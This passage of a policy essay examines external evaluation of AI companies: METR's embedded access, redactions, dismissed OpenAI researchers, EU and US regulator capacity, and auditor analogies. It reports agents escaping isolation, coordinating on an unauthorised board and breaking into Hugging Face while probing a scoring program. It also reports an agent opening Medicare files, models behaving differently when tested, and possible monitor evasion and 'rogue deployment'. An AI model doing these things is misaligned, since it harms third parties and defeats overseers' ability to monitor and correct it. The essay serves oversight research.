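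The figure covers only the problems OpenAI picked for the audit, which one of its models often failed and which were more likely to be flawed. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the full test.

Flawed checks make models look worse than they are, but the audit also found that all the leading models it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which makes them look better. An overseer could not correct a score for both errors without knowing how large each one was. A quick review by experts would not have been enough either, since three experts had independently checked every problem before OpenAI released the set and flawed checks still remained. In the later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each problem.

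OpenAI recommended a different test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's tasks are broken. Engineers counted 249 broken tasks out of 731, while an automated review under human supervision counted 200. The two counts differed most over checks that let incomplete work pass. OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, but it was also giving up a test on which the best score had reached 80 per cent.

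To rely on a score like this, an overseer needs someone who can read a sample of the tasks and the model's failed attempts. A good programmer could do much of that work without knowing how to train an AI model.

### Testing the right version

A sound test is misleading if the developer supplies a different model from the one it releases. A developer can do this without intending to deceive. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the evaluators' results no longer apply to it.

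Evaluators may need a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests when they measure what it can do, but they need the version customers will use when they test its safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. The overseer has to know which version produced each result. She also has to compare the instructions and filters that the company adds around the model, as well as the weights, because they all affect its answers.

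A model may also detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. Its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour and reported it. It might be more worried about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model could have become either better behaved or better at avoiding OpenAI's monitoring. METR says evaluators can't tell which from the usual tests before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

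## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026 a few outside evaluators began to get the deep access to AI companies' internal systems that METR had said they would need. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, using its computers and alongside its staff, but for another organisation. Anthropic expects such evaluators to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

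Having outside evaluators work inside AI companies is the closest anyone has come with AI to the 1946 proposal that inspectors should also be researchers. METR's staff do their own research on how to measure models' abilities, so they have practical experience of testing. But METR doesn't train leading models, and its staff probably know about that work mainly from talking to people who do it. In Collins and Evans's terms, they have contributory expertise in testing but mostly interactional expertise in training.

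Embedded evaluators have less power than inspectors would have had under the 1946 plan. The plan's Authority would have run or licensed the whole industry, so no operator could have asked the Authority's scientists to leave. An embedded evaluator works at the invitation of the company, which chooses her, gives her a laptop and decides which records she can open. She can report alarming findings, but she can't order the company to stop.

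### What four companies showed METR

METR's earlier reviews each covered one company's documents. When it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, METR obtained more evidence by asking follow-up questions, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. In February and March 2026, METR conducted a more ambitious exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it published the results in May.

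For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators examined the AI agents that the companies use internally. Agents are AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR used this information, its own tests and published research to assess whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to go rogue. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make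 one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

METR could test the models itself, but it relied on the companies for much of what it knew about how the models were used inside them. If a company had left an awkward fact out of its answers, METR would have had few ways to notice. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

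A company could withdraw without the public finding out until it had approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether any companies besides the four named ones took part and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. They could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

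METR also admits that it held back to stay on good terms with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but a regulator could not learn from the report which company was the least careful.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

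METR's second assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, covered only Anthropic and studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

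METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relied mainly on an index that combines many test scores into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8.

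Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

Access affected the estimate because some models were unreleased. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could still claim that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. He says that including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR's choice of method made a bigger difference, so an overseer with all the data would still need someone who could judge the analysis.

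METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may well have been true, but an outsider had to see the private version to know how close the company was to doubling its pace.

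In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that might speed up other developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish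 accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster.

American officials had a similar worry about an international atomic agency in 1946. METR now understands Anthropic's research much better than the public does, but it can't share much of that understanding. Readers no longer have to rely only on Anthropic's word, but they do have to trust METR's judgement.

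### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI let researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the researchers' main technical contact.

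METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

With complete records, a competent programmer could have counted the agents and messages. But the investigators had to know how such tests work and how models reason in writing to work out what the agents were trying to do. They also had to treat that reasoning with caution, because it is not always a reliable guide to why a model acted as it did.

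METR and Redwood benefited from records that the agents had produced before anyone expected an inquiry, whereas UN inspectors in Iraq worked for four years before they got comparable documents from the chicken farm. But METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI to provide the records and partly on its staff to explain them.

METR and Redwood described their investigation as brief, and because it covered only one incident, it could not establish what OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere. KJZZ reports that OpenAI has since been reviewing its agents' activities and notifying other organisations whose systems they affected. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president described the Hugging Face incident. Senators who could not have read 70,000 messages themselves could question someone whose organisation had studied them.

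### When the operators don't know

The consultants of 1946 wanted inspectors to be as well informed as the operators, which is enough only if the operators know what is happening in their own plants. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 without the company's knowledge. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

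OpenAI took even longer to notice another case. In June one of its agents opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people. The company learned of this in August.

An inspector who met the 1946 standard by knowing everything that OpenAI's staff knew in July would still not have known about the Medicare files. To find the incident, she would have needed records of what the agent had done, and enough time and skill to search them for something nobody had told her to look for. Access to the company's records can therefore be more useful to an inspector than access to its conclusions.

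A uranium plant could leak or break down unexpectedly, but it couldn't break into another organisation. AI agents can take actions that nobody ordered, and a company may run far too many of them for its staff to watch, so the victim may be the first to notice. Hugging Face could recognise an intrusion without knowing whose software was responsible, much as the engineers in West Virginia could measure a car's exhaust without reading its code.

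Operators can also be unsure how to interpret information they do have. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. That would not help with dangers that Anthropic itself has missed. Evaluators who only read a company's reports will tend to miss what the company has missed, but those who run their own experiments on its models may discover something it doesn't know.

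### What the companies promised and what followed

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside AI companies and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House accord later that month.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on the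 same risks.

Evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). Without access to the architecture, an evaluator knows less than the operators. She probably doesn't need it to investigate what an agent did last week, but she might need it to judge whether a new design would make the next model's reasoning harder to monitor.

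METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices are not subject to Anthropic's veto. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review written under older terms. They had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, though it did neither.

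Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. NDTV reports that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the review.

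OpenAI had tried a more restrictive arrangement before it made its pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into the company to study a system that monitors its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

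OpenAI told the outside evaluators that it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Evaluators who have to leave before a company fixes such flaws can't tell whether it fixed them properly. Continuing access would let them go back and check.

In mid-October UA.News still described OpenAI's plan for embedded evaluators as a promise. Negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic had been difficult. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The companies also feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals.

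### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR (2025) asked for funding for all three of its main areas of work. Anthropic's other large partnership is commercial. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards.

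*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent as well as expert, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. The managers of Accenture's evaluation business might hesitate to publish a damaging report about a company that pays for much of their work, even though Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client.

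METR has no fees to lose, but Anthropic could withdraw METR's access. METR has criticised the company anyway. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is encouraging, but it depended on the company's tolerance of criticism, and a company with more to hide could choose a friendlier evaluator.

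### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the company had really dismissed him for warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

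Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It says all three people it dismissed violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The three had written a letter urging the company to keep working with evaluators, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

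Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the details of the alleged violations. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish, but the dismissals could still frighten other employees because they don't know the details either. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that embedded evaluation works only if safety researchers, executives and evaluators can trust one another. The dismissed researchers also asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. That request seems sensible whichever side is right about the dismissals.

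### What employees can tell an evaluator

An embedded evaluator may have access to far more documents than she can read. An employee can tell her which test result surprised the team, which experiment they abandoned, or why a chart leaves out the first three months. Much of this is not written down. She might work it out eventually, but the people who did the work can tell her in a few minutes. They can also warn her that she is asking the wrong question, if they feel free to do so.

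Fifteen interviews, the approximate number that METR held at Anthropic, may not be enough to find the right person by chance. Suppose 20 people in a company of 3,000 know about a violation. If an evaluator picks 15 employees at random, her chance of interviewing at least one of the 20 is about

1 − (1 − 20/3,000)^15

or 10 per cent. She can do better by choosing people from the relevant team, but she may not know which team that is. She therefore needs people who know about the violation to come to her.

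If each of the 20 people has a 10 per cent chance of telling the evaluator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 2 per cent, the figure drops to 33 per cent. Both figures assume that they decide independently. In practice, a well-known dismissal may frighten all of them at once, and the evaluator may hear from nobody.

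METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with their staff. This would avoid the problem UN inspectors had in Iraq, where officials videotaped the conversations. But privacy protects an employee less if only a few people could have known what she told the evaluator, so she may also need a promise that the company won't punish her for what she said.

Even honest estimates from employees can mislead an evaluator. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR estimated that the company's overall pace had only about doubled. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who finishes her own tasks much faster may still have to wait for a training run or a colleague's decision. An evaluator has to know enough about how the research works to see this,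 or she might report that Anthropic's progress had sped up twelvefold.

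## Whether public regulators have the expertise to oversee AI

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A public authority may have a legal right to examine a company's models, but it still needs people who know what to look for. It can employ experts, license private auditors, or rely on the company's own staff.

Government experts are independent of the AI companies they oversee. But governments hire slowly and pay less than those companies do, and an official who stops working with new models soon falls behind. Private auditors can start sooner and may already have tested several companies' models. However, the companies they audit usually pay them, and the regulator has to know enough to tell a good auditor from a bad one. A company's own staff know the most and can answer questions immediately, but the company decides whether to promote or dismiss them.

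### Staff and budgets in three governments

Britain has hired the most technical experts. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, the government department responsible for it. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece that praises the institute, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But the institute is not a regulator, and it tests unreleased models because the developers have agreed to let it.

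The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. It employs more than 140 people, and over 40 of them work in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to these units in 2027, for a total of about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200.

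Some of the 40 will be lawyers, paralegals and administrators. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers one-year contracts that the office can extend up to a total of six years, so experienced people will have to leave these posts. Applicants had to be EU citizens and apply by early September 2026 for jobs that may start in 2027 if the budget allows. By comparison, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access about five weeks after promising to bring evaluators in.

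Pay is also a problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn over a million dollars. Some applicants took other jobs while they waited months for an answer. The British institute pays more than the civil service usually does and can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year.

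The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its budget at $11 million and the request for 2027 at $28 million. The British institute has roughly eight times CAISI's current budget. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year, although his own bill to establish it in law provides $20 million. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million.

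Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants them to join the government for "tours of duty". This would keep CAISI's knowledge current, but its staff would be thinking about their next job, which might be at a company they had tested.

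CAISI has published tests of Chinese models and has voluntary testing agreements with five American developers, but political disputes may have kept its staff from working. In *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 post on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball claims that senior officials fired a new CAISI director within days of hiring him. He adds that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model, and could not even talk to other agencies. Ball used to work on AI policy in the White House and now has ties to OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, though he says the post does not represent the company's views.

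*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that industry sources described CAISI to the New York Times as "sidelined". This fits Ball's account but doesn't confirm the dismissal or the order.

Ball also argues that officials who lack expertise can be too strict. In his view, the administration was restricting new models because nobody in it could say what would make them safe enough to release. OpenAI had an interest in fewer restrictions, but the argument is plausible, because an official who can't judge a safety case may find it easier to reject it than to take responsibility for approving it.

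Even the British institute's experts have limits. The institute led the experiment in which a skilled team correctly judged only one of five models, even with access to the models' internals. More money would help CAISI and the AI Office catch up with the institute, but all three would still be unable to answer some questions about models.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may evaluate a model itself if the company's answers are not enough to show whether it is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt an investigation by raising an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts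 to carry out the evaluation.

In July the European Commission adopted detailed rules for such evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation lets the Commission demand a model's weights and source code, and any access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off software that would record what the evaluators do. Iraqi agents bugged UN inspectors' offices to learn where the inspectors were going next, and a developer could learn nearly as much by reading an evaluator's questions.

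The European Commission's legal powers to inspect AI models exceed any access METR has negotiated. METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, but the Commission could demand it if an evaluation required it. A company that refuses access can face a fine. But officials who receive a model's weights need to know how to examine them, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the AI Office has only begun to build secure facilities for testing models.

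So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Officials can easily spot a missing summary, but they will need someone who has carried out an evaluation to judge the leading developers' answers.

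In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had broken out of their tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but her staff still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

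Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information, which suggests it had not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models.

The companies may also dispute whether the law applies. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models on the market, and the agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Commission would gain power over such a model only after something had gone wrong.

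### Licensed auditors

A government that can't hire enough experts can authorise private ones. California passed two laws on this in 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators. AB 1405 creates a public registry of evaluators. A registry helps companies and officials find auditors and check who they are, but being listed doesn't make an auditor competent.

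Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether developers of the most powerful systems should be required to have evaluators working inside them, and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. California therefore began setting standards for auditors before it had decided what a good audit was. Without that definition, an official can check an auditing organisation's qualifications and finances but has little basis for rejecting its work.

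It will be hard to define what an auditor must know. In guidelines on AI evaluation for policymakers, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and that auditors should also examine the incentives inside the company. Few firms employ all these people, so officials would learn more about what an auditor can do from separate licences for subjects such as biological weapons or hacking than from a single general one.

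In Congress, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would place outside evaluators inside leading AI companies. OpenAI supports it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) treated the bill as still pending in late November. Its list of questions for the next Congress included who would license and pay the auditors. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

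Miranda Bogen, who used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, points out that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody has the power to act on their findings. The European Commission can do so by ordering a company to restrict or withdraw a model. However, O'Shaughnessy argues that when audits are compulsory, companies tend to do the minimum that the law requires, and their staff may be less willing to work with an auditor on deeper changes.

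### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a system of licensed verification, and the non-profit Fathom has proposed a similar one. In both, the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private organisations to check that developers achieve them. Fathom's version would be voluntary for developers and would give those that took part some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to deliver the outcomes could lose its licence.

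The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that credit-rating agencies worked under much the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities, paid an agency to rate how safe they were, and could go to another agency if they didn't like the rating. The agencies had government recognition, but a strict one would have lost business immediately, years before a lax one faced consequences for its mistakes. Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete on speed and price in the same way, and to do no more than the rules require.

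The credit rating agencies failed. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up. The commission blamed Moody's faulty models as well as pressure from paying customers. The agencies had plenty of financial experts, but those experts underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Independent experts using the same models would have made some of the same mistakes.

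Supporters of licensed verification can reply that the government would judge verifiers by results, which the rating agencies' customers did not do until it was too late. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, also argues that independent verifiers would keep technical facts separate from political decisions. Competition might encourage verifiers to invent better tests, and officials wouldn't need to understand those tests if they could see whether the outcomes were good.

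This reply works for frequent harms but not for rare disasters. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year with a careful verifier and 2 per cent with a careless one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

0.99^10 ≈ 90 per cent

with the careful verifier and

0.98^10 ≈ 82 per cent

with the careless one. An official who initially thinks the two equally likely should be only about 53 per cent confident, after ten quiet years, that she licensed the careful one. To find out sooner, she would have to examine the verifier's work, and she would need experts for that.

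Scholl considers a system that assigns verifiers to companies at random, which would stop companies from shopping for lenient verifiers. He thinks this would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That seems too pessimistic, because the government could still drop verifiers who do poor work and pay more for better methods, though it would again have to know which methods were better.

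### What the FAA left to Boeing

Relying on a company's own staff is normal in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. Flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA worked this way.

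Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

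MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed and to move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided what pilots had to learn said they didn't.

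A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had given different groups of officials fragments of information about MCAS, and nobody at the FAA had assessed the whole system. An engineer who had seen a complete description would not have needed rare skills to question software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down based on readings from one sensor.

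The FAA expected to rely on people who did understand the system. About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act on the agency's behalf, supervised by an FAA office of about 40 people. A US House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several of the authorised employees knew about the test but didn't report it to the FAA.

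Boeing's authorised employees may have had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The FAA had left MCAS out of its training requirements because of what Boeing told it.

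Delegating let the FAA use its few experts on the riskiest parts of a design, but it depended on Boeing to tell it which parts those were. An AI regulator that lets developers assess their own models has the same problem and may be worse off. Boeing's engineers at least knew what MCAS could do, while OpenAI's staff didn't know in July 2026 that their agents were attacking another company.

The FAA learned more about the danger after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash but did not ground the aircraft. Its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

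### Judges who come from the industry

People who can judge leading AI models have often learned to do so at the companies that build them. The AI Security Institute lists former leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its senior staff, and the EU's AI Office hired one of its early technical experts from Google. Hatheway points out that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. If governments refused to hire anyone with ties to the industry, they would have trouble finding enough experts, just as UNMOVIC had trouble finding enough people who had made weapons.

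Former employees can tell an authority where a company is likely to hide a problem, but they may also share the company's assumptions or hope to work there again. Research on finance is mixed on whether the prospect of a job makes people lenient. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts gave more favourable ratings to companies that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues reported in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively. A lawyer can impress future employers by winning difficult cases, whereas a rating analyst or AI tester who hopes to work for a particular company has more reason to favour it.

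The European Commission has chosen to review outside experts' ties to AI developers rather than ban all such ties. Before appointing an outside evaluator, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff, owners or resources. METR, for example, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission would have to consider these, but might still decide that METR's experience outweighed the risk of a conflict of interest.

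Changing who pays the auditors could also help. Anthropic and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists both want companies and governments to pool the money, so that no company pays its own evaluator. Good evidence for a version of this idea comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Many auditors falsely reported readings just below the legal limit.

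For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone.

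The rechecks are harder to do in AI. Two competent people measuring smoke from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely depending on how METR treated cheating. Auditors would have to agree on such choices in advance and keep their records so a second team could repeat part of the work. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so others can judge their quality.

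A central fund would not make evaluators independent if companies still decided whom to let in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly who worked on both of the state's new laws, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to invite them back. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. If a law required this, companies would find it harder to punish a critical evaluator, though they could still be slow to answer questions.

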